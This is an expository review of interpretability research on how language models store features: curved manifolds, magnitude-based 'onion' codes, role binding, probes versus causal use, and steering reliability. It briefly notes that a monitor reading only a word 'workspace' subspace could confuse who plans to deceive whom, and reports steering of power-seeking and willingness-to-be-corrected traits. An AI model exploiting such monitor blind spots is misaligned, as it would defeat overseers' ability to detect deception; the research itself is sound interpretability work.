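*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why a model might represent a quantity along a curve that uses extra dimensions. Suppose a quantity z runs from 0 to 1. If a model stores z along a straight line, its dot product with any fixed vector is largest at one end. If the model stores the pair (z, z²), the dot product with (1, −1) is z − z², which is largest at z = 0.5, so a single neuron can respond to middle values. This is close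 to Olah's efficiency argument, but for quantities it favours curves over lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a rippling curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between two other ways of representing 150 counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while putting them all on one line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

Modell and colleagues also extend the formula for linear storage to cover curves. An activation is still a sum over the features present, but each feature contributes

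strength × v(value)

where v is a vector of length one that can change with the feature's value within a space reserved for that feature. Under the older hypothesis, v is fixed. If nearby values have similar vectors in a certain precise sense, Modell and colleagues prove that distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values.

Modell and colleagues checked this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, distances along the curve and distances between years had a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it needs checking on other models. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so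 they showed the shape of the curve but not that GPT-2 uses it.

A curve's role is hard to infer from its shape. In a later study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" According to earlier work by Feucht and others, which Todd and colleagues build on, the model calculates the answer using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than a circle with twelve positions. The circle of months may represent the starting month while these other circles compute the sum.

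The model answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to bring the activations closer to ideal circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly better than the 71.9% from ordinary training. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%, but copying the 16 most changed directions recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have improved something other than the circles it targeted, and Todd and colleagues conclude that neater circles alone aren't enough.

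### Circles made from directions

A circle can also appear when every feature has its own direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which words appear in a passage. Each of the 10,000 possible words was a yes-or-no feature with one direction, and the networks had to represent them all in 1,000 dimensions or fewer.

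The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January appears with December and February more often than with August, so the network saved space by giving months that occur together similar directions. Overlap between directions usually causes interference, but here it helped. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which often occurs with it. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. When the networks had more room, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far also produced a circle of months.

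This result makes circles weaker evidence against even one-dimensional linearity, because a plot of the activations can't distinguish one feature with twelve values from twelve features that lie in the same plane. It may also explain why GPT-2 has circles of days and months even though it can't do the arithmetic. It explains the helix and the counting curve less fully, because the models that have them seem to calculate with the shape itself.

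Prieto and colleagues found that circles and maps can also form without such correlations in the training data. They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities. The second network arranged the cities as a map. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network was 97.9% accurate originally and still 93.2% accurate when only the two coordinate directions were kept. Removing only those directions reduced its accuracy to 22.4%.

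Prieto and colleagues call such features "value-coding" because the distance along a direction gives a value, such as a longitude. They contrast these with "presence-coding" features, which indicate whether something is there. They believe value-coding features may be an exception to mathematical linearity. The problem is with scaling, not addition. A stronger "Arabic" feature means the text is more clearly Arabic, but doubling a longitude gives a different place, and doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

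Whether this breaks additive linearity depends on what we count as the feature. If the feature is longitude, its strength is the longitude, and doubling the vector correctly doubles the value. If the feature is the city's location, the model needs a separate way to represent how strongly the location is present. A circle provides this, because doubling both the sine and the cosine doubles the radius without changing the angle. A flat map centred on the origin does not, because two cities in the same direction from the centre would differ only in strength. This problem goes away if every city's vector also has the same nonzero component perpendicular to the map, because each city then lies on its own ray.

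One could likewise describe the circle of weekdays as two one-dimensional features, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. Engels and colleagues would object that the two are not independent, but their definition concerns the statistics of the activations, not the model's calculations. When GPT-J adds a and b, the inputs to many neurons rise and fall as cosines of a, b and a + b, so sines and cosines may be closer to the variables the model uses for addition than "the number" is. This argument can save one-dimensional linearity, but it requires giving up the assumption that weekdays and numbers are features.

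### Steering along the curve

If a model reads a feature from a curve, moving an activation along the curve should give more sensible results than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

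Along the curve, the model's most likely answer went from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any single day. The worked example would suggest this result, since the middle of the straight path carries little information about the day.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along curved and straight paths and measured how far its answer probabilities deviated from those it gives without steering. The total deviation was on average 2.8 times as large for the straight path as for the curved one: 0.93 versus 0.34 for weekdays, 1.09 versus 0.36 for months, 6.95 versus 2.42 for letters, and 13.49 versus 5.21 for ages.

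This comparison favours the curve by design. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" there. In a more convincing reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. Still, curved and straight steering start and end at the same points, so a single vector is enough for someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

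*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests curved paths on broader traits, such as power-seeking and humour, in two small models. The method gives each activation new coordinates based on products of its entries, moves it in a straight line in those coordinates, and converts the result back, which makes the path through the original space curved. The paper compares this with adding the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the trait. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, awarded by another language model.

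| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Willingness to be corrected | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
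| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

The paper's abstract describes curved steering as consistently better, but in the table the curved path won ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one. Some of the wins and some of the losses were very large. Beating one linear method also doesn't show that every linear method would fail. On Phi's multiple-choice questions, for example, the straight method had almost no effect, so a different direction or layer might have worked better.

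Raval and colleagues also estimated that distances along the surface where activations lie are often longer than straight-line distances, and rejected the linear hypothesis on that basis. This is evidence against a flat arrangement, but distances along a circle are also longer than straight-line distances, and a circle can satisfy both addition and scaling.

### Saved or changed

If the strong claim is that every feature has a single direction that gives its value, the counting curve and the helix are good counterexamples. Models demonstrably use the variables these shapes represent, and one direction captures each variable only partly. The examples don't refute the claim that *nearly* all features are one-dimensional, because nobody knows what share of a model's features such features make up. But numbers, dates and positions in a text are ordinary variables, and Gurnee and colleagues report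 similar curves for a variety of ordered concepts.

The broader definition is consistent with these examples, but it supports a different claim from the original one. A list of directions would no longer be enough to catalogue a model's features. The list would include all ten features for character counts, but it wouldn't show that they belong together or in what order. And a single steering vector couldn't shift every value of a feature forward by the same amount.

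The broader claim also needs limits, because without them it is true of any model. Suppose Modell and colleagues' formula allowed a single feature whose space is the entire activation space. The formula would then always hold, since every activation is some strength times a vector of length one. To rule this out, the claim must require many features, each with only a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues include this requirement in their version of the hypothesis and also require each feature to be irreducible.

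With those limits, the broader claim predicts that features add without altering one another, and finding a curve doesn't test that prediction. If it holds, replacing the day on a circle should have the same direct effect on the next layer's weighted sums whatever else the activation contains. Engels and colleagues' main intervention can't test this, because it replaced everything outside the circle with an average. Gurnee and colleagues came closer by subtracting one count and adding another while leaving the rest of the activation in place. The model then broke the line as though the count had changed.

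## Representations that are not sums of directions

Olah's two conditions, addition and scaling, allow circles and helices but rule out some other codes. A code fails the scaling condition if making a vector longer changes what it stands for. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a code in small networks and presented it as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

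### Using size to store position

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single vector, its state, after each token. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much each new token changes the state. They trained these networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The network reads the sequence and then a marker, after which it has to output the symbols in order, receiving each one as its next input. When the marker arrives, the state has to contain every symbol and its position.

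The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by the length of the vector, whereas a linear solution would give each position its own set of directions. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network recovers the sequence by removing one symbol at a time, like peeling the layers of an onion.

They also built a toy model of the code, in which each symbol's vector is 0.4 times as long as the one before. Suppose there are only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The state for the sequence A, B, A is then

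A + 0.4B + 0.16A = (1.16, 0.4)

A has the larger entry, so the model outputs A and subtracts A at full size, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). Now B has the larger entry, so the model outputs B and subtracts 0.4B. That leaves (0.16, 0), so the last output is A. Later symbols together can never outweigh an earlier one, because the sum 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... stays below 0.67. Any factor below 0.5 would work.

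A linear probe can read the first symbol from such a state but not the second. The table shows all sequences of length two.

| Sequence | State | First symbol | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.4, 0) | A | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) | A | B |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) | B | A |
| B, B | (0, 1.4) | B | B |

The four states lie on a straight line, in the order shown in the table. Along this line the first symbol changes once, but the second changes at every step. A linear probe can divide the line at only one point, so it can't separate the states whose second symbol is A from those whose second symbol is B.

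The state is still a sum of vectors, so the addition condition holds. The scaling condition fails, because lengthening 0.4B to B changes "B in second place" to "B in first place" instead of strengthening it. We could instead treat the symbols as the features, with each symbol's strength encoding the positions where it occurs. This resembles the value-coding features discussed earlier, such as longitude, but a slightly larger longitude means a place slightly further east. Here a strength of 1.16 means "first and third", 1.4 means "first and second", and 1.3 doesn't correspond to any set of positions. The sum looks linear under this new description, but the network still needs a nonlinear procedure to find the next symbol.

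### How the researchers found the code

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a linear code. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position in the sequence. They then ran the network on two sequences and copied the dimensions for some positions from one state into the other. If the code was linear, the network should output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried assigning dimensions to pairs of neighbouring symbols.

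To test the onion code, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, and replaced a symbol by adding

scale for the position × (vector for the new symbol − vector for the old one)

In the toy example, adding 0.4(A − B) to (1.16, 0.4) gives (1.56, 0), which is the state for A, A, A. The table shows how often each kind of edit succeeded and how often a linear probe recovered the whole sequence for networks with different numbers of entries in the state.

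| Method | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy dimensions for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Copy dimensions for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

The networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly at every size. Copying dimensions fails in the smallest networks because every position uses the same directions, so changing any direction disturbs the whole sequence. An ordinary nonlinear probe also did poorly, with 4% accuracy at size 64, while a probe that removed the layers one at a time reached 97%. In the Othello case, a generic nonlinear probe found information that linear probes missed, but here it would have missed the information too.

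The scaled edits also work in the largest networks, where each position has its own dimensions, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edits imitate the larger networks' gates, which also close in order as the sequence goes on. The evidence for the onion code in small networks is that these edits work there and the linear ones fail.

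A state of 64 entries has room for a linear code, even though such a code would need 270 directions for thirty symbols in nine positions and an onion code needs only 30. A shortage of space therefore does not explain the effect of size. Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. With 64 entries, these networks still solved the task perfectly, and they stored the sequence linearly: copying the dimensions for pairs worked 95% of the time, and a linear probe got 89%. Small networks adopted the onion code only when feedback from their own outputs let them remove each symbol after producing it.

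### Magnitude codes in language models

Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have to fit a great many features into a relatively small residual stream, so codes similar to the onion code might be useful there. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that an onion code suits only information that a network reads in a fixed order. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and can use attention to look up any of them, so there is less need for it to pack a whole sequence into one vector with an onion code.

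Three months after the paper appeared, Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the jury's still out" on nonlinear representations in very small models. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey includes only one onion code, the one in the GRU.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied whether the length of an activation matters in language models. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes worked almost as well on activations rescaled to the same length as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Length still affected steering. When they rotated activations strongly towards a concept, making them up to 20% longer could improve the model's predictions of ordinary text, with little change in how strongly the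 concept was expressed.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found a task on which length mattered more than direction. They moved the activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model, by the same distance either by rotating them or by changing their length. Small rotations damaged next-word prediction about 40 times as much as length changes of the same size. But when the model had to choose between sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", larger changes in length reduced its accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while equally large rotations reduced it only to 87.9%. The pattern differed in models with another kind of rescaling step.

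This does not necessarily mean that Pythia stores "plural" as a length. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, which removes most of the effect of a change in length. But the layer then adds its output to the original stream, so the output has less influence than it should when the stream is longer than usual, and more when it is shorter.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a closer parallel in transformers without the usual position markers. With random initial weights, the entries of an attention layer's output vary less at later positions, so their spread carries information about position. This happens because attention with random weights roughly averages the tokens so far, and an average of many unrelated vectors tends to be shorter than an average of a few. The result shows that the architecture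 can provide a magnitude signal for position, but not that trained language models store words in layers.

Measuring the length of whole activations can't show whether a model uses an onion code. In the toy example, the states for "A, B" and "B, A" have the same length and differ only in direction, because an onion code depends on the relative sizes of its parts. Rescaling the residual stream wouldn't erase these relative sizes. A search for onion codes would have to test whether the same direction represents different things at different sizes.

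### Dog bites man

A plain sum of word vectors doesn't record the order of the words. Suppose "dog" is (2, 1) and "man" is (1, 3). Then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both add up to (3, 4) plus the vector for "bites". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of recording which thing plays which part.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, collected proposed solutions from several decades of research. One is to multiply each word by a matrix that depends on its role before adding:

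A × (the biter) + B × (the bitten)

If A and B are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, A × dog and B × dog will be nearly perpendicular, so a later layer can detect "dog as biter" with a dot product. Each attention head does something similar when it multiplies the information it moves by its own matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

Another proposal, the tensor product representation, comes from Paul Smolensky's work in 1990. It calls the words fillers and gives each role a vector too. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies the whole filler by each entry of the role vector in turn. Let the biter's role be (1, 1) and the bitten's role be (1, −1). Then

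dog as biter = (2, 1, 2, 1)

man as bitten = (1, 3, −1, −3)

Their sum is (3, 4, 1, −2), while "man bites dog" gives (3, 4, −1, 2). The first half is the plain sum in both cases, and the second half depends on who bit whom. Averaging the two halves recovers the biter, which is (2, 1), or "dog", for the first sentence and (1, 3), or "man", for the second. Recovering a filler is therefore a linear operation, and it is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

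Once the roles are fixed, multiplying a filler by a role vector is the same as multiplying it by a matrix, so the two proposals are closely related. The onion code also fits this scheme. Its role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. No linear operation can separate the positions because these numbers are all multiples of one another.

### Fitting fillers and roles to real models

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether trained networks use filler-role structure. They started with recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. For each network, they fitted an equation that binds every symbol to its position, adds up the results and applies one linear transformation. When they replaced the network's state with the equation's prediction, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on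 average. Linear probes could not fully recover the sequences from some of these networks, so filler-role structure can describe states that linear probes can't fully decode.

They then fitted the equation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They used the activation at the full stop, which summarises the sentence, in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The equation accounted for more than 60% of the variation in each of these models, and for more than 90% in three models designed to turn sentences into vectors.

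The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object. If each word made a contribution that depended only on the word and its role, the sum of the three contributions would account for all the variation. In the language models, it falls short by up to 40%. The shortfall may come from an imperfect fit, or from features that depend on a combination of words, such as whether the scene is plausible. Those features could have their own directions, so the shortfall doesn't refute additive linearity, but it shows that a list of words and roles is incomplete.

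The fitted equations could also replace several standard tools. Zhang and McCoy used them to derive linear probes that mostly matched the accuracy of trained probes, and to edit activations. In one test, the model was given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to predict the next word. The usual way to change the answer from "actor" to "linguist" is to copy in an activation from a second prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used the equation to calculate the difference between "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject". Across layers and positions, the effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

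A model might not need fillers and roles for any of this. It could store "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two unrelated features and add them in the ordinary way. A good fit can't rule this out. In the editing experiments, the equation had 128 numbers for each of 82 words and four numbers for each of three roles, which is enough to give every word-role pair its own arbitrary vector.

New combinations are a better test, because if the pairs are unrelated, examples of "scientist" as an object should not help predict how the network represents "scientist" as a subject. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the same kind of equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. Zhang and McCoy found similar generalisation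 in an exploratory test. McCoy and colleagues also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by changing "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues add that having an unrelated feature for each pair of a word and a role would be impractical because there would be far too many features. Fifty thousand words in 20 roles make a million pairs. The main difficulty is that a model would have to learn each pair separately, including pairs that were rare or absent in its training data. Storage space is less of a problem, because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

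Binding of this kind extends the linear hypothesis rather than contradicting it, because the activation is still a sum, each pair of a word and a role has a direction, and a linear operation recovers the word. But "dog" no longer has a single direction. A sparse autoencoder would probably list "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" as separate entries, without showing that the matrices relating them also relate "man as biter" to "man as bitten". Wattenberg and Viégas call such entries echo features. The autoencoder might also miss rare pairs.

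### Binding across tokens

A transformer can avoid much of the problem because it doesn't have to represent a whole sentence in one vector. If the activation at "dog" is dog + biter and the activation at "man" is man + bitten, ordinary addition is enough to represent who bit whom.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to distinguish agents from patients in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Their sentences varied word order and grammar independently of who did what, so a probe couldn't succeed by relying on word order. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even for pairs of words absent from their training data. This suggests that the models represent a role in much the same way whichever word fills it.

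But when Dawlah and colleagues restricted the same probes to the "workspace", a small part of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words, the probes did worse than on a random subspace of equal size. A monitor that reads only those words could therefore confuse "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model", even though the full activation distinguishes them.

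Wattenberg and Viégas also describe ways of linking tokens that fit the linear hypothesis less well. For example, two tokens might share an identifier, an arbitrary vector that marks them as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that some transformers do this. The identifier shared by Ann and her pie could be different in every text, so no fixed direction would mean "belongs to Ann", and finding the link would require comparing two activations. Additive linearity describes only what a single activation contains, so it doesn't cover such links.

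Language models seem to combine several methods of linking. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the last token's activation with the one from a prompt that asked about Ann, where Ann came second and loved pie. The model should answer "jam" if the copied activation meant "second in the list", "ale" if it meant "whatever Ann loves", and "pie" if it pointed directly to pie.

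All three effects occurred. In longer lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two methods mattered more. A model that combined all three predicted the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. These experiments replaced whole activations, so they show what the models use to look up an answer, but not whether "second in the list" or "Ann" has its own direction.

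## Does a direction that reads or steers a concept show how the model stores it?

Most of the evidence that language models store concepts as directions comes from linear probes, which show what a dot product can recover from an activation, and steering vectors, which show what changes the output. Neither result alone establishes that the model stores the concept along the direction used and relies on it.

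### Formation and use

A claim about formation is that the model has computed a feature and we can read it from an activation. A claim about use is that the model's later computation relies on that representation. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as a period when probing flourished and identified many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Those findings were about formation, and showing use requires separate evidence. GPT-2, for example, represents the weekdays in a circle but can't calculate with it.

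Both kinds of test can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, but no later layer reads it, because the model computes its verdict by another route. A probe that reads this entry is always right, although the entry has no effect on the verdict. The second entry is 0 for every review, so it stores nothing about them, but later layers do respond to it. Setting it to 1 would make the model call the film great.

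Suppose a researcher tries the direction (1, 1). Its dot product with the activation is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, so it is a perfect probe too. To steer a negative review toward positive, the researcher adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gets (0, 1), which has a dot product of 1 with the direction. The second entry is now 1, so the model calls the film great. The direction works for both reading and steering, even though the model never used the first entry or wrote to the second. Makelov and others call such results interpretability illusions.

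### Sentiment, read and changed

The evidence that a model stores a concept as a direction is stronger when several methods find roughly the same direction, and when both changing it and erasing it affect the model's output. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) came close to this standard in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used five methods to look for a sentiment direction, with template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", in which the sentiment words were either all positive or all negative.

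Two of the five methods used the labels. One took the difference between the average activations for positive and negative adjectives, and the other trained a logistic regression probe. Two more, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, did not use labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), replaces the part of an activation that lies along a direction with the corresponding part from another prompt, and adjusts the direction until the replacement changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them.

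The first column of the table shows how well each direction distinguished positive from negative words in ordinary web text, using labels from GPT-4. It covers only the most extreme 0.1% of readings at either end. The other columns show how often swapping values along the direction reversed the answer of another model, Pythia-1.4b, on the templates and on real film reviews.

| Method | Words read correctly, GPT-2 small | Template answers reversed, Pythia | Review answers reversed, Pythia |
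|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAS | 86% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | – | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The reading along this direction also depends on context, not only on how positive a word usually sounds. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", in GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the reading at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

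Erasing the direction gave the clearest evidence that the model uses it. The researchers took reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and removed the DAS direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance, while removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average one lowered it by 19. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been storing a summary there, and almost all the information in it that mattered for this task lay along one direction.

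This is good evidence that the models represent sentiment linearly and use that representation, but weaker evidence that sentiment has only one direction. Tigges and colleagues swapped activations at the adjectives and verbs in GPT-2 small's sentiment circuit. Swapping along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3% of answers, while swapping along all directions reversed 97%. They suspect that their direction might split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility with pairs of texts that keep the event fixed while varying the sentiment and how the writer uses it.

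The table also shows why it is risky to infer from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the direction it finds. Logistic regression read the concept most accurately, but on real reviews its direction reversed less than a third as many answers as the DAS direction. The two columns come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but such a gap is possible even in a perfectly linear model, because a feature's storage and readout vectors can differ. DAS may also have had an unfair advantage, because it searches for whatever changes the answer, including directions like (1, 1) in the example above. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that it may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. But DAS was trained only on templates and still worked on real reviews, so these problems are less likely to fully explain its success.

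### Steering that works on average

Sentiment is a favourable case. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each dataset, they subtracted the activation at the answer without the trait from the activation at the answer with it, and averaged the differences over many questions to get a steering vector. They then added this vector, multiplied by values from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the log-odds of the answer with the trait changed. They call the slope of this change steerability.

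Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which can hide opposite effects on different questions. If the slope is 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is 1 and the vector looks useful. Tan and colleagues measured the slope for each question and found that it varied widely in every dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

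Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. A vector might work well when the trait's answer was labelled B and poorly when it was labelled A, or better for "Yes" than for "No", and the preferred label varied between datasets. The researchers had already balanced the labels in the training data, which should cancel any simple push towards one letter. These biases still accounted for a large share of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

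Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or too poor, that the models may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the models may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for steerability. This suggests that the cause lies in the datasets rather than in one model, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear storage, since a behaviour that both models stored nonlinearly would also be hard to steer in both. The dependence on answer labels seems more likely to come from a badly estimated direction, or from one whose effect varies with the prompt.

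Tan and colleagues also point out that successful steering on prompts like the ones a vector came from shows only that the model is roughly linear near those prompts, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The linear hypothesis requires the same direction to work elsewhere. To test this, they added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and compared steerability before and after. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors that worked in the original setting mostly kept working, which is modest support for the stronger kind of linearity. They transferred somewhat better when the model already behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a practical limitation, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

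### Looking for signs of failure in the activations

If steering fails because the model lacks a suitable direction, there might be signs of this in the activations before anyone tries to steer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for these signs in Llama-2-7b-Chat using 36 datasets of the same kind.

One sign was agreement among the training examples. A steering vector is an average of many differences, one for each pair of answers. In the six datasets that steered best, the individual differences mostly pointed the same way as their average. In the six that steered worst, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it. The other sign was how well the vector separated the two groups of answers. Braun projected each activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

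d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within a group

Datasets with a higher d′ steered more reliably.

Braun concludes that steering vectors fail because one fixed vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. A nonlinear feature could produce scattered differences. If weekdays lie on a circle, for example, the step from each day to the next points in a different direction, and the seven steps add up to zero. But a dataset that mixes several linear features would also produce scattered differences. Suppose half the questions about power-seeking are really about money, with a difference of (1, 0), and half are about influence, with a difference of (0, 1). The steering vector is their average, (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with either, although both features are linear.

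Low separation along a steering vector is ambiguous too, because it can occur even when the concept is linear and the steering vector is correct. Braun shows a dataset whose two groups overlap considerably along the steering vector, even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well. For example, suppose positive activations start at (1, 1) and negative ones at (−1, −1), and the length of the text then adds anything from −5 to 5 to the first entry. The groups overlap heavily along (1, 1), but the second entry still separates them perfectly, and adding (2, 2) still turns a negative activation into a positive one.

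Braun used 250 pairs of examples, which is usually enough for a stable direction. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. So if the direction is wrong, it is because the examples vary in something other than the intended behaviour, and more examples of the same kind won't correct it.

Braun also made steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions and some with worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well overall but pointed in noticeably different directions, so they can't all be the model's own direction for the behaviour. Each may contain some of the direction that matters, mixed with other things the prompts had in common. So even when successful steering is good evidence that some direction affects the behaviour, it is poor evidence of exactly which direction the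 model uses.

### A direction for truth that reverses

A direction can also work well in one context and mean something else in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer filled in, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" followed by either "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell the factual answers from the false ones.

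The probe worked on new questions. But when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's readings reversed too. It may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the factual one. To avoid this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify factual answers in both.

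They tested the new probe during two longer conversations, one of which was a published discussion in which a chatbot talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented the chatbot's lines as Gemma's own earlier replies. By the end, the probe still rated answers to basic science questions correctly, but for questions on the topic of the conversation, it rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A similar conversation that Gemma took part in had much the same effect.

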